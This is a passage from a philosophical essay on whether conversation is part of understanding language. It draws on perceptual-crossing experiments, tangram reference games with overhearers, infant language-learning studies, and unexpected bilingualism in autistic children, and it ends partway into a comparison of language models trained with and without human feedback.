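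The new result answers the objection that players might as well have been clicking automatically, but it also makes an individualist explanation easier. If Ana keeps still while something brushes back and forth across her, and it then stops and waits while she brushes back and forth across it, she has good evidence that it is responding to her. She could not have obtained this evidence without Ben, so his participation is an enabling condition, but she can still be the one who draws the conclusion.

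Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the cooperative version with ten pairs in Mexico City. Players reported a clear experience of their partner after 44 per cent of correct clicks when the partner was also correct, 20 per cent of correct clicks when the partner wasn't, and 16 per cent of wrong clicks. Being right made no statistically detectable difference to how clearly players rated their experience of their partner unless the partner was right too. Hermans and colleagues had found the same pattern in adolescents.

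Froese and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong reading of these findings. On the weak reading, interaction partly constitutes each player's perception of the other, but each player has a separate experience. On the strong reading, the players share a single experience. The evidence for the strong reading is thin. The researchers had expected clearer experiences when the two clicks came within three seconds of each other, but they found no direct link. After they accounted for success, timing and learning over the trials, one player's clarity rating was almost unrelated to the other's. They suggest that the interaction alone may account for the social quality of the experience. Still, if two people shared one experience, we might expect them to agree about how clear it was.

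The weak reading has a simpler alternative. Ana could not feel Ben click, so his click did not make her experience clearer. A good exchange gives both players good evidence, which makes them both more likely to be right and to feel sure. Joint success would then be a sign of a good exchange, and each player's experience would still depend on the evidence that player had received.

Some of the ratings also count against closely identifying the experience with the interaction. In the 2020 study, players gave 48 of their 85 rated wrong clicks one of the two highest ratings, so they often had a strong impression of their partner while in contact with something else, or with nothing identifiable. In the 2014 study, one player clicked correctly 11 times, and the partner was also right in nine of those cases, but the player reported no experience of the partner in any of the 11. An enactivist could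 say that the wrong clicks followed real contact earlier in the trial, or that the constitutive claim applies only to some cases. The first reply needs checking against the recorded movements. The second is consistent with what enactivists have said elsewhere, but they would then need a way to tell which cases the claim covers.

*Using minimal human-computer interfaces for studying the interactive development of social awareness*, a further analysis of the 2014 experiment, distinguishes being aware of the other's attention, being aware that the attention is mutual, and attending together to some feature of the interaction. In its preliminary results, only attending together was associated with significantly clearer awareness. For *Dancing together in virtual space* (2025), Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues asked 54 people to describe their encounters in their own words. One player wrote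 of leading and being led at the same time, and compared it to a "blind dance". Another tried to catch the partner, then waited to be caught. Players more often described both seeking contact and waiting to receive it than people did in earlier studies with more natural settings. These descriptions fit the recorded turn-taking, but a feeling of moving as one does not show that the recognition belongs to the pair.

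Froese's group has also begun to take physiological measurements of the players. OIST's *Experiment Information* (2025), a sheet for participants at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, lists equipment for measuring brain activity, heartbeat, skin response and breathing. The 2020 paper proposed that the players' brain activity might synchronise when they recognise each other. If it does, there will be more to explain about how the players coordinate, but it will still be an open question whether their interaction is part of their understanding, because their brains might synchronise simply because each player is responding to the other.

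### Finding a person and understanding one

Even if the constitutive reading were right, it would not follow that interaction is part of understanding language. Ana and Ben find out only that somebody is there. A pulse on the finger does not stand for anything, and neither player has a message that the other could misunderstand. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) uses perceptual crossing to study what drives might lead simulated agents to prefer interacting with each other without any outside reward. It notes that inventing signs for other things in the world is a much more stringent requirement.

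Finding a partner matters to conversation. According to Clark and Brennan, a listener must notice that somebody has spoken before she can understand what was said, and players who alternate between moving and waiting are taking turns, as speakers do. The delayed video call is closer to the dispute about language because it concerns what somebody's words conveyed. But an individualist can treat it like the exchange in the kitchen, by saying that the delay caused the first speaker to change what she wanted to say and that each speaker understood, or misunderstood, individually.

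A linguistic equivalent of the 2009 result would be a pair who reliably end up with the right bowl although the listener cannot tell which bowl the speaker means. If Ana asks for "the blue bowl" and Ben doesn't understand the words, he can hold up one bowl after another while she shakes her head until he reaches the one she wants. They will succeed every time. It would be strange to say that the pair had understood Ana's request, since Ana knew from the start which bowl she wanted and Ben never worked it out from what she said.

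In the interactionist's strongest example, Ben's question made Ana choose a bowl. Perceptual crossing involves no such choice, because the experimenters decide in advance which object on the line is the partner, and the players can't change it.

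## People who take part in a conversation and people who overhear it

Unlike the players in perceptual crossing, who could not speak, the pairs of people in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) could speak freely, but they had to find words for things that have no names.

### How a description becomes a name

In one experiment, eight pairs of students worked with an opaque screen between partners. Each student had the same twelve cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made up of seven simple shapes. One student in each pair, the director, had the cards in a particular order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. Psychologists call tasks of this kind reference games. The pairs made few mistakes (about 2 per cent), and directors used fewer and fewer words to describe the figures,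 from an average of 41 per figure in the first round to 8 in the last.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, follow one figure through the earlier study. In the first round, the director said that it looked like someone trying to climb stairs, with one foot well above the other. The matcher asked about a slanted diamond on the right side. The director agreed and added that it seemed to be off the back. The pair used 54 words and six turns. In the third round the director called the figure "the person climbing the stairs", and in the sixth just "stair climber".

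A matcher could also replace the director's description with her own. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left, and the director used her description in the next round.

Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement between particular partners a conceptual pact. One pair may say "ice skater" for the same thing that another pair calls "ballerina". According to Galati and Brennan (2010), partners who settle on the same term can signal that they are talking about the same thing and looking at it in the same way. Speakers tend to keep to a pact with the same partner even when the surrounding objects change, but go back to longer descriptions with a new partner.

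Directors may have shortened their descriptions partly because they got tired or became better at describing tangrams, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 pairs, who saw some figures in every round and others only once. Descriptions shortened more for the repeated figures. Descriptions can also shorten without a partner. In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer found that people who talked into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people with a listener, and later experiments found some shortening in people who wrote descriptions alone.

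Clark and his colleague argue that when a speaker refers to something, the phrase is only a presentation, which the other person still has to accept. They contrast this with what they call the literary model, in which the speaker produces a phrase as if writing for a distant reader, and the reader works out what it stands for.

An individualist can agree with all of this and describe it as two people each learning something. By the sixth round, the director knows which figure the matcher will pick on hearing "stair climber", and the matcher knows which figure the director means. The important question for interactionism is whether a third person who hears every word but can't reply learns the same thing. Clara was in this position in the kitchen, and she seemed to understand as well as Ben did, but that case was easy because there were only two bowls.

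### Listeners who could not reply

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, added an overhearer to the tangram task. The addressee worked with the director as usual, while the overhearer listened to the same conversation and tried to arrange the same figures. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests vision-language models on a similar task, summarises the results. Addressees matched the figures almost perfectly, while overhearers got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. Another group of overhearers, who listened to recordings that began in the third round, got only 68 to 73 per cent right, even though they could stop and restart the recording.

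Schober and Clark concluded that people in a conversation and people who overhear it understand it through different processes. According to *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), their view is that participants actively build a mutual understanding, while overhearers only take in the result. If they are right, Ben was helping to build an understanding in the kitchen and Clara was not.

The late overhearers' low scores are easiest to explain by a lack of information, which an individualist expects to matter. They had missed the first two rounds, when the descriptions were longest, and someone who first hears "stair climber" in round three has to guess why the figure got that name. The overhearers who listened from the beginning are more interesting, because they heard the same words as the addressees and still did worse.

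### Why addressees do better

Schober and Clark favoured the explanation that an addressee can hold up the conversation until she is satisfied that she has understood. If she has narrowed the figures down to two, she can ask about the diamond. An overhearer with the same two candidates can only hope that someone else asks. The director moves on when the addressee has understood, which may be before the overhearer has.

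The director may also choose words that suit the addressee. Clark and Murphy (1982) called this audience design in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, and argued that listeners rely on it. When Ana says "the usual bowl" to Ben, he can assume that she expects him in particular to know which bowl she means, but Clara may not know.

Or overhearers may simply pay less attention, since nobody is talking to them. This is a problem in some of the older studies. Kraut, Lewis and Swezey (1982) had people describe the plots of films, and found that listeners who could respond freely retold the story better afterwards. But Catchpole (2006) points out in *Interaction in dialogue* that the experimenters had told these listeners to be as responsive as possible, which probably made them concentrate harder.

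*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) reported an experiment in which inattention is less likely to explain the results. A director told a builder how to put together ten small Lego models. In one condition, the two could talk, but the director could not see the builder's blocks. In another, directors recorded their instructions on tape, and builders used the tapes a week later. Directors and builders could take as long as they wanted, and builders could rewind the tapes.

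| | Models with a mistake | Blocks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Director and builder talking | 5% | 0.8% |
| Builder using a tape | 39% | 12.5% |

The builders with tapes took care. They paused or rewound about eight times per model and spent longer on each one than the pairs who talked. The experimenters also gave the worst tape to a second builder. The first had got all ten models wrong, with 53 per cent of the blocks misplaced, and the second got nine wrong, with 47 per cent misplaced. This was only one tape and one extra builder, but it suggests that the instructions were mainly at fault.

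The directors who made the tapes knew that a builder would rely on them, so they could design their words for a listener, but that listener could not answer back. In one live session, a director told the builder to put a blue block on top of the four yellow blocks farthest from him. The builder asked whether these were the ones closest to the green, and then mentioned that the green was still not attached. Each remark gave the director a chance to catch a mistake before the next instruction depended on it.

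I think this is good evidence that replies improve instructions, but weaker evidence about why overhearers do worse, because an overhearer of the Lego conversation would have heard the builder's question and the director's answer, while the builder with a tape had neither.

Audience design has some effect even without interaction. Fussell and Krauss found that when people wrote a description for a friend, the friend understood it better than a stranger did. But much of what looks like design seems to come from the exchange itself. In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013) asked people to describe abstract shapes in writing. When no one could reply, people wrote longer descriptions for others than for themselves. When others could reply, the first message about each shape was about as short as a note to oneself, and the describers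 added more as the conversation went on. They apparently relied on their listeners to tell them what was missing. If so, the first two explanations describe much the same process, since the addressee's questions lead the speaker to words that suit her.

### A silent partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tried to separate what a listener knows from the listener's place in the conversation. A director went through six rounds with one matcher, then started again with a second matcher and the same figures. The researchers varied where the second matcher had been during the first six rounds.

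| Where the second matcher had been | Time for their first round | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent member of the group | 70 seconds | 15 |
| In the next room, watching the figures and listening by video | 128 seconds | 23 |
| In the same room, able to hear but not to see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |
| In another room, doing something else | 196 seconds | 30 |

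The people in the first two rows had seen and heard the same things, yet those who had watched by video took nearly twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that a speaker can't be as sure that a bystander has paid attention and picked up the right information, and so is less ready to use the short names. The delay would then be partly due to what the director believed about the listener. People sitting a metre from the director may also have paid closer attention.

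Either way, the result is a problem for the view that replying produces understanding. The silent members of the group had asked no questions and proposed no names, yet they did far better than newcomers, and directors spoke to them almost as though they had been part of the conversation all along. An interactionist can answer that they had been part of it, because the director could see their faces and had been told to expect them as partners. But if being silently present is enough, interaction can be much less active than the questioning and rephrasing that seemed to help people understand each other in the kitchen.

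### How much an outsider can follow

Hearing other people's questions can help someone who can't ask any. Fox Tree (1999) played recordings of the tangram task to overhearers. Some heard a director and a matcher talking, and others heard a director speaking to a matcher who had to stay silent. Those who heard a conversation picked out more of the figures. Catchpole replicated the result and discusses several possible reasons for it. Two people may describe the figure in two ways, one of which may suit the overhearer. Conversation contains more phrases such as "I mean" and "you know", which may help listeners follow how a description is put together. The matcher may also ask a question the overhearer has.

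Clara learned which bowl Ana wanted in the last of these ways. Catchpole observes that hearing two points of view can't explain the whole advantage of being in a conversation, because if it did, overhearers would do as well as addressees.

Addressees do not always do noticeably better when they speak up. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, ran the tangram task online with 83 pairs, who typed to each other. In the first round, matchers chose the wrong figure on 20 per cent of the trials in which they sent a message and 23 per cent of those in which they stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replying may still have helped, because matchers may have asked mostly about the harder figures and might have got many more of these wrong without asking. Silent matchers also differed from overhearers, since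 they could have asked questions and the director saw after every trial which figure they had chosen.

Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, give a better idea of how much an outsider can understand. They showed newcomers written messages from other people's reference games and asked them to pick the right figure out of twelve. In the first test, which presented messages from many different games in no particular order, newcomers were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy depended more on the figure being described than on whether the message came from the first round or the last. In an exploratory analysis, newcomers also did better with descriptions that resembled other people's, as we would expect if a pact usually builds on associations that most speakers of the language already have.

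The researchers then picked ten games in which the pairs or groups had developed especially private-looking names. Some newcomers read a whole game in its original order, and others read it shuffled. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, and having been a matcher in the original game multiplied them by about another 4.4. For example, if a newcomer got 60 figures in 100 right from shuffled messages, reading in order would raise this to about 77, and having been a matcher would raise it to about 94.

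The original players therefore had a large advantage over the newcomers, and it did not clearly shrink in later rounds. Boyce and colleagues warn that the two groups may have put in different amounts of effort, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to being able to reply, though it would be surprising if replying explained none of it. The study does rule out the idea that only the people who made a pact can understand it.

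### Reading without asking

People understand novels, newspapers and instructions on medicine bottles, often very well, without interacting with the writers. Most reading is like this. A reader of *Middlemarch*, for example, can't ask George Eliot what she meant. So people don't need interaction in order to understand.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs anticipated this. They regarded conversation as fundamental, and novels and newspapers as "derivative or secondary". Without a listener to share the responsibility for understanding, a writer must take on most of it. Clark and Krych add that reporters and novelists seem to have learned, through training and experience, to write and revise so that few readers misunderstand them. The directors with tape recorders had no such training, which may be why their builders had so much trouble.

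This is a plausible account of how writing comes to work without replies, but it only covers what happened before the reader opened the book. The reader may have learned the language by talking, and the writer may have learned from earlier readers' complaints. Like Clara's years of conversation, these would be historical enabling conditions at most. Saying that a reader holds an imaginary conversation with the author doesn't help, because an imaginary author can only give answers that the reader has thought of.

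Interactionists claim only that interaction is part of some understanding, so the fact that people can understand things by reading books doesn't refute them, but it does make their claim harder to defend in ordinary cases. If Ana had left Ben a note asking for the blue bowl with the chipped rim, he would have known which bowl to fetch, just as he did after asking her. The conversation could still have been part of his understanding when he did ask, just as carrots can be part of one soup even though other soups have none. But an interactionist has to explain why asking was part of Ben's understanding and not just something that helped him reach it.

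The overhearer experiments don't give a reason to think that interaction is part of understanding. When a listener has to work out which figure a speaker means, being able to reply is an important contextual factor. It raises success from perhaps 80 per cent to nearly 100, though listeners usually succeed without it. It may be an enabling condition when the speaker's words fit two figures equally well and nothing else distinguishes them. The reply isn't part of what the listener then understands in either case.

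It takes two people to make a conceptual pact, which may make pacts look more promising for interactionism, but a third person can learn one by overhearing it. If a couple both call their unreliable old car "the Duchess", their lodger can learn the name by listening at breakfast, and he will understand them when they say that she won't start. Most of the time, the overhearers also worked out what the names meant. They made more mistakes than the addressees, but that doesn't mean their understanding was of a different kind. To show a difference in kind, an experimenter would have to compare addressees with overhearers who had picked out every figure correctly, and find that the overhearers still failed to understand something.

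## Children who learn a language from people and children who learn it from screens

The adults who overheard the tangram conversations already knew English. Babies who hear a new language know none of its words and still have to learn which differences between its sounds matter. Very young babies can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language, but between six and twelve months they become much worse at telling foreign sounds apart. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American babies by exposing them to Mandarin. This worked when a person in the room spoke it, but not when the babies were exposed to a recording.

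### Five hours of Mandarin

The researchers recruited 32 nine-month-olds from homes where people spoke only English. They randomly assigned half to sessions in Mandarin and half to the same kind of sessions in English. Each baby had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. The babies sat on a blanket, one to three at a time, about a metre from a native speaker, who read children's books to them for ten minutes and then played with toys for fifteen. Four speakers took turns. They spoke in the high, exaggerated voice that adults use with babies, made frequent eye contact, and called the babies by name.

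Between two and twelve days after the last session, the researchers tested whether each baby could hear the difference between two Mandarin consonants that English doesn't have. The two test syllables were identical except that the consonant was loudest after about 30 milliseconds in one and about 100 in the other. The baby heard one syllable over and over. Sometimes it changed to the other, and if the baby turned her head within six seconds, a mechanical toy started up as a reward. On about half the trials the syllable stayed the same, and turning counted as a mistake. A baby who turned on 60 per cent of the changes and kept still on 70 per cent of the other trials would score 65 per cent, the average of the two. A baby who turned at random would score about 50 per cent.

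In a second experiment, another 32 babies of the same age had their Mandarin sessions on DVD. The DVDs showed the same four speakers with the same books and toys, filmed so that they seemed to be looking at the baby. Half of these babies saw and heard the recordings, and the other half only heard them. Both groups heard more Mandarin than the babies with live speakers, about 50,000 syllables on average compared with 33,000.

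| What the babies heard | Babies tested | Attention (1 to 5) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin from a live speaker | 10 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| English from a live speaker | 11 | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on video | 15 | 2.8 | Similar to the English group |
| Mandarin on audio | 13 | 1.5 | Similar to the English group |

The American babies who had heard Mandarin from a live speaker also did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. But the comparison included only ten American babies, so only a large difference would have shown up.

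### What a live speaker adds

The attention scores come from an observer who rated how closely the babies attended to the speaker, the books and the toys, or to the screen. They suggest another explanation for the result. The babies may have learned nothing from the recordings because nobody responded to them, or because they weren't paying enough attention. If attention explains the result, anything that held a baby's attention as well as a live speaker should work as well, and interaction would be one of several ways to get babies to listen.

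Kuhl and colleagues point out that the video group attended more than the audio group but learned no more. This is weak evidence against the attention explanation, because the observer rated how much the babies looked at the screen, and the audio group had no picture to look at. Those babies may have been listening while they looked elsewhere. A better check would be to compare babies who attended equally well to a person and to a video. The ranges of the scores overlap, so there were some such babies, but probably too few to settle the question.

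The comparison between live speakers and recordings also has two weaknesses. The researchers assigned babies at random within each experiment, but not between the two. Six of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group did not finish, compared with one of 16 in the video group. If the restless babies left, the ten who stayed may have been unusually good listeners.

Kuhl and colleagues think attention and motivation are probably part of the explanation. They add that a live speaker looks at the toy she is talking about, and a baby who follows her gaze may find it easier to pick out the word for it. A later experiment with Spanish supports this. Babies from English-speaking homes had twelve sessions with live tutors before researchers measured their brains' responses to Spanish sounds (Conboy, 2015). According to Neuroscience News' *Social Skills Linked to Second Language Learning in Infants*,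 the more the babies had shifted their gaze back and forth during the sessions, the stronger their responses were. But babies who are quick to learn sounds may also be quick to look where adults look.

Kuhl and colleagues also compare babies with songbirds. Blindfolded young zebra finches can learn a song from a tutor if the two birds can peck and groom each other. But finches also learn songs from recordings they play by pressing a key, with no other bird to interact with.

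The Mandarin experiment varied whether a person was in the room. To find out whether the person's responses matter, researchers would need a live speaker who ignores the baby, or a speaker on a screen who can see and answer the baby. *Let's Chat*, a study of toddlers and video, used responsive speakers on a screen and concluded that their responses alone were not enough to help toddlers learn words. It also discusses evidence that an adult sitting beside the child affects whether the child treats the video as a social interaction.

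### A second baby in the room

The person beside the child need not be an adult or know the language. In 2018, Kuhl, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and Adrian Garcia-Sierra published an experiment in which 31 nine-month-olds watched language videos either alone or with another baby. The babies quickly learned to start a video by touching the screen. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that babies who watched in pairs later showed more mature brain responses to the language's sounds than those who watched alone. Babies who had more new partners also did better. The pairs' advantage did not come from watching longer, seeing more videos or touching the screen more often.

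Two babies in front of a screen can interact. If one squeals and the other turns to look, each has affected what the other does. But neither knows the language in the video, so neither can repeat a word for the other or point to the thing it names. The speaker in the video knows the language but can't respond. Each baby is therefore interacting with one person and learning the language from another, which isn't what people usually mean when they say that children learn language through interaction.

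Kuhl suggests that a partner makes a baby more alert, and that alert babies learn more. This would explain why new partners helped, since an unfamiliar baby is more exciting than a familiar one but knows no more of the language. If she is right, the companion was a contextual factor, like better lighting for someone doing a jigsaw puzzle. The researchers interpreted the brain responses of the babies who watched alone as an early stage of learning the sounds, so those babies seem to have learned something too. Perhaps touching the screen helped them, as pressing a key helps finches, or perhaps brain responses can detect learning that a head-turn test misses.

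Older children do learn from videos. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a review of research on children aged three to eleven, describes many experiments in which children knew more of the words in a video after watching it. But these children already had a language, and they were learning single words.

### Autistic children who speak an unexpected language

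Researchers have long doubted that children could learn a whole language from a screen. Kissine, Luffin and colleagues (2018), in *Noncolloquial Arabic in Tunisian Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describe an older study of hearing children whose deaf parents exposed them to plenty of radio and television, hoping this would teach them to speak. The children's spoken English was severely delayed.

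The strongest evidence on the other side comes from autistic children. Autism affects how people communicate and interact, and many autistic children start to speak late. Some of them pick up a language that nobody around them speaks, apparently from videos, television and games. Researchers call this unexpected bilingualism. In *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, the mother of a three-year-old says that her daughter learned English by herself from nursery rhymes at 18 months. Another mother describes a five-year-old boy who pauses a programme, writes down a word that interests him, and remembers it.

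Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron (2026), in *Early manifestations of unexpected bilingualism in minimally verbal autism*, tried to find out how common this is. They asked the caregivers of 296 children aged two to six, in and around Montreal, which languages the children used and which languages people spoke around them. The sample included 119 autistic children, 53 per cent of whom spoke very little. Another 102 children had other diagnoses, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and 75 were typically developing. The researchers counted children as unexpectedly bilingual if they named letters or numbers in a language that no one spoke around them.

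*Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 38.7 per cent of the autistic children (46) were unexpectedly bilingual, compared with 14.7 per cent of the children with other diagnoses (15) and 12 per cent of the typically developing children (9). The proportion was about three times as high among autistic children as among typically developing children; the paper's figure of 4.38 times more likely compares odds. The most common unexpected language was English. Caregivers of the autistic children mentioned only sources for the unexpected language that don't respond to a child as a person would, such as online videos, television and tablet games.

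The researchers chose letters and numbers because many autistic children take an early interest in them, and because even a child who hardly speaks may name them. But this criterion is easy to meet. A four-year-old from a French-speaking family whose only English is counting to ten would meet it.

The study also depends on what caregivers know. In *When language surprises*, a podcast from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, Ostrolenk says that the true rate may be higher, because parents can't always recognise a language they don't speak. She mentions parents who had insisted that nobody around their child spoke Spanish. They learned that the child was counting in Spanish only when a Spanish-speaking daycare worker told them. So parents may also overlook a person who speaks the language, which would make the true rate lower.

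### What these children know

Kissine and colleagues had earlier looked for evidence of grammar. Tunisians talk to one another in Tunisian Arabic, but writing, formal speeches and many cartoons are in Modern Standard Arabic, which has a more complicated grammar. Most children need years of schooling to master it. The researchers recorded autistic boys whom clinicians had heard using the standard language, in conversations of roughly ten to fifteen minutes in which the adult spoke only Tunisian Arabic. Five of the seven boys used Modern Standard Arabic, or a mixture of the two, in between 39 and 68 per cent of their utterances.

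One of the five was a boy of five and a half who was still in kindergarten. While retelling a cartoon, he said that a character "didn't say anything bad". He chose a negative word that requires a special form of the verb and got the form right, although the standard language has an easier way to say the same thing. Later he gave the Tunisian verb for "open" the ending that a standard verb would have. He is unlikely to have heard that combination in a cartoon, so he was probably applying a rule rather than just repeating a line.

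The other boys had all started school, where children learn Modern Standard Arabic, and one was nearly eleven. Another mostly borrowed single words and phrases from games and school. All five also spoke Tunisian Arabic, which shares much of its vocabulary with the standard language. So they were learning a second, related variety of Arabic, which is easier than learning a language from nothing.

English and French are much further apart. In *Enhanced pitch discrimination in autistic children with unexpected bilingualism*, Dumont, Belenger and colleagues tested autistic children aged nine to sixteen in French-speaking Belgian families. According to their parents, twelve of the children used English, although nobody used it daily at home and their schools did not teach it. Six of them had said their first words in English or in both English and French. Many of the parents were uncomfortable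 speaking English, so the children probably did not learn it from them.

Ten of these children took a standard English test on which English-speaking children their age average 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 100 and averaged 65, so at least one did as well as a typical English-speaking child, but most did much worse. The two who refused the test used advanced grammar and vocabulary when a researcher talked to them informally. The children averaged only 74 in French, which they had heard from people all their lives, so the screens can't be the only reason for their low English scores. The Russian boy described in *Unexpected Bilingualism* (2021), who picked up English by himself while hearing little of it around him, also had difficulties in both languages.

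Dumont and colleagues suspected that unexpectedly bilingual autistic children pay unusually close attention to sound. They played pairs of tones and asked whether they were the same. When the tones differed slightly in pitch, these children noticed the difference 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for other autistic children and 54 per cent for non-autistic children. The researchers suggest that children who hear such fine differences may find ordinary speech confusing, since nobody says a word the same way twice. A recorded clip sounds the same every time, and some autistic children replay a favourite clip hundreds of times.

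In a further experiment, Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism*, tested whether these children are also quick to notice grammatical patterns. In a game, children pressed a green button when they heard a particular made-up word, such as "nuf", and a red one when they didn't. Each sentence had three words, and "nuf" came third whenever "fal" came first, whatever the word in between. English has similar patterns, such as "she" requiring the ending on "runs" in "she often runs". All the groups slowed down when the researchers removed the pattern, so they had all learned it. But only the eleven unexpectedly bilingual children had become steadily faster while the pattern was in place, by about six milliseconds per trial. They may have learned English because they are good at finding such patterns, or become good at finding them by learning English.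 They may also have been more interested in the game, since many of their parents said they were interested in languages generally.

### Whether interaction is needed to learn a language

People who say that children need interaction to learn language may mean that they need it to learn any particular language, so that a child can learn English only by talking with someone in English. The Belgian children are good evidence against this, at least for autistic children. Their knowledge was uneven, but it went well beyond counting, and there is no obvious person they could have learned it from.

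A more cautious claim is that a child needs interaction in some language before learning another from a screen, and none of these studies refutes it. The Belgian children's families spoke French, and the Tunisian boys' families spoke Tunisian Arabic. The children whose first words were in English come closest to a counterexample, but people had presumably been talking to them in French since birth. In the ACAMH podcast, Gagnon says that most of the children in the Montreal study could also use the local language to some degree, and that social interaction may have helped them. In *Active Language Development During the Autistic Developmental Plateau*, he writes that the contributions of social and non-social input "remain to be determined". Raising a child without conversation to settle the question would be unethical, but researchers can train one language model with feedback and another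 without it.

Gagnon and his colleagues claim only that some autistic children can learn language without interaction, and he says that the study doesn't show the same for children who are not autistic. Ostrolenk goes further and says that typically developing children cannot learn a language without some social interaction. The evidence for this is weaker than she suggests. Twelve per cent of the typically developing children in her own study named letters or numbers in an unexpected language. *Screen language dominance*, a case study from Sweden, cites reports of typically developing Swedish preschoolers who use English in everyday communication, and concludes that there isn't enough evidence to call learning from screens unique to autism. Researchers have rarely tested how much of a foreign language typically developing children can learn from screens.

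Theories that emphasise social interaction hold that children learn a language gradually by working out what people mean to tell them. Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon (2021), in *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, argue instead that people have an inborn orientation towards complex structures, which autistic children can apply to language without learning it socially. Dumont and colleagues argue more narrowly that unexpected bilingualism seriously challenges any theory that makes interaction an absolute prerequisite for grammar. That seems right for the grammar of an additional language. For a first language, interaction could still be a historical enabling condition. In Kuhl's experiment it may have been only a contextual factor, since the babies given recordings might have learned the sounds with more time or a better way of holding their attention.

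These cases are consistent with Davidson's argument, because the history of exchanges it requires need not be in English. A child who has learned what a cow is by talking with her parents in French can learn the English word from a cartoon. A child who had learned a first language entirely from recordings would be much harder to reconcile with his argument.

### Why this leaves the constitutive claim open

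These experiments could not show that interaction is part of understanding. Even if every baby needed a live speaker to learn the sounds of a language, the sessions would at most have made later understanding possible. Kuhl's test also did not measure understanding. It measured whether babies turned their heads when one consonant replaced another, which a baby can do without knowing any Mandarin words.

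Unexpected bilingualism can't refute the constitutive claim either, since that claim covers only some understanding. But it weakens the interactionist's reply that overhearers and readers owe their understanding to years of conversation. A Belgian child who follows an English cartoon hasn't had years of conversation in English. The interactionist has to appeal instead to the child's conversations in French, which taught the child what conversation is like but not what the English words mean.

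Grammar and vocabulary are also only part of understanding what people say. Ben knew all the words in "the blue bowl" and still had to ask which one Ana wanted. Kissine and colleagues note that autistic people often continue to have trouble working out what somebody means in a particular situation, even when their grammar is typical. Many autistic people who learned their language from their families have this trouble, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to screens, though an interactionist might take it as a sign that the children who learned from screens learned a language without fully learning to understand people. An individualist can say that grammar and working out what someone means are separate abilities, so a person can be good at the first and poor at the second.

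## Language models trained with and without feedback

Developers can train a language model without conversing with it. In training by prediction alone, a program shows the model some text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's internal values so that it would give the actual next word a higher probability, and moves on to more text. Nobody responds to the model's output, and that output doesn't affect which text the program shows it next.

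### Ranked answers

Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, a model might give four answers to a question about how to stop milk boiling over, and a paid annotator ranks them from best to worst. The developers use many such rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to answers that annotators are more likely to prefer. In the standard method, if one answer scores one point higher than another, annotators should prefer it about 73 times in 100. The language model then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

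Training with feedback can make a large difference to users. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. Contractors rated InstructGPT's answers above those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than 100 times its size.

Training with feedback is closer to interaction than training on prediction is, because what the model produces affects what it learns next. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, compares this training to having chefs cook dish after dish and criticising each one, instead of handing them cookbooks. The comparison is imperfect because a critic can tell a chef that the soup needs salt, while the model gets one number for a whole answer and can't get an explanation of what was wrong.

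Ranking is also a poor example of communicative interaction. An annotator who ranks answers about boiling milk isn't trying to boil milk and doesn't reply to the model. The reward model that later does the scoring is a fixed program, so it doesn't adapt to what the language model does. Developers can collect new rankings of the adjusted model's answers, which gives the model some influence on what people do next, but this is much less interactive than Ben asking Ana which bowl she wants.

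### "Is" or "are" after a misleading noun

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that the comparison with children is still useful. They treat a model trained by prediction as an idealised statistical learner, and human rankings as an idealised form of the feedback a child gets when an adult nods or asks what the child meant. They suggest that if the rankings make a model's language more like people's, feedback may explain something in human learning that exposure to language alone does not.

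Their evidence comes from sentences such as "The dog with the cats is/are". People sometimes choose "are" here because "cats" is the nearest noun. The researchers took sentences and human results from a 2016 experiment and gave the sentences to two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. One, davinci, was trained by prediction alone, and the other, text-davinci-003, was also trained with human feedback. The sentences varied in whether the subject and the second noun were each singular or plural, and whether the second noun came in a phrase like "with the cats" or a clause like "who ate the cakes". Adding some ordinary sentences gave nine types.

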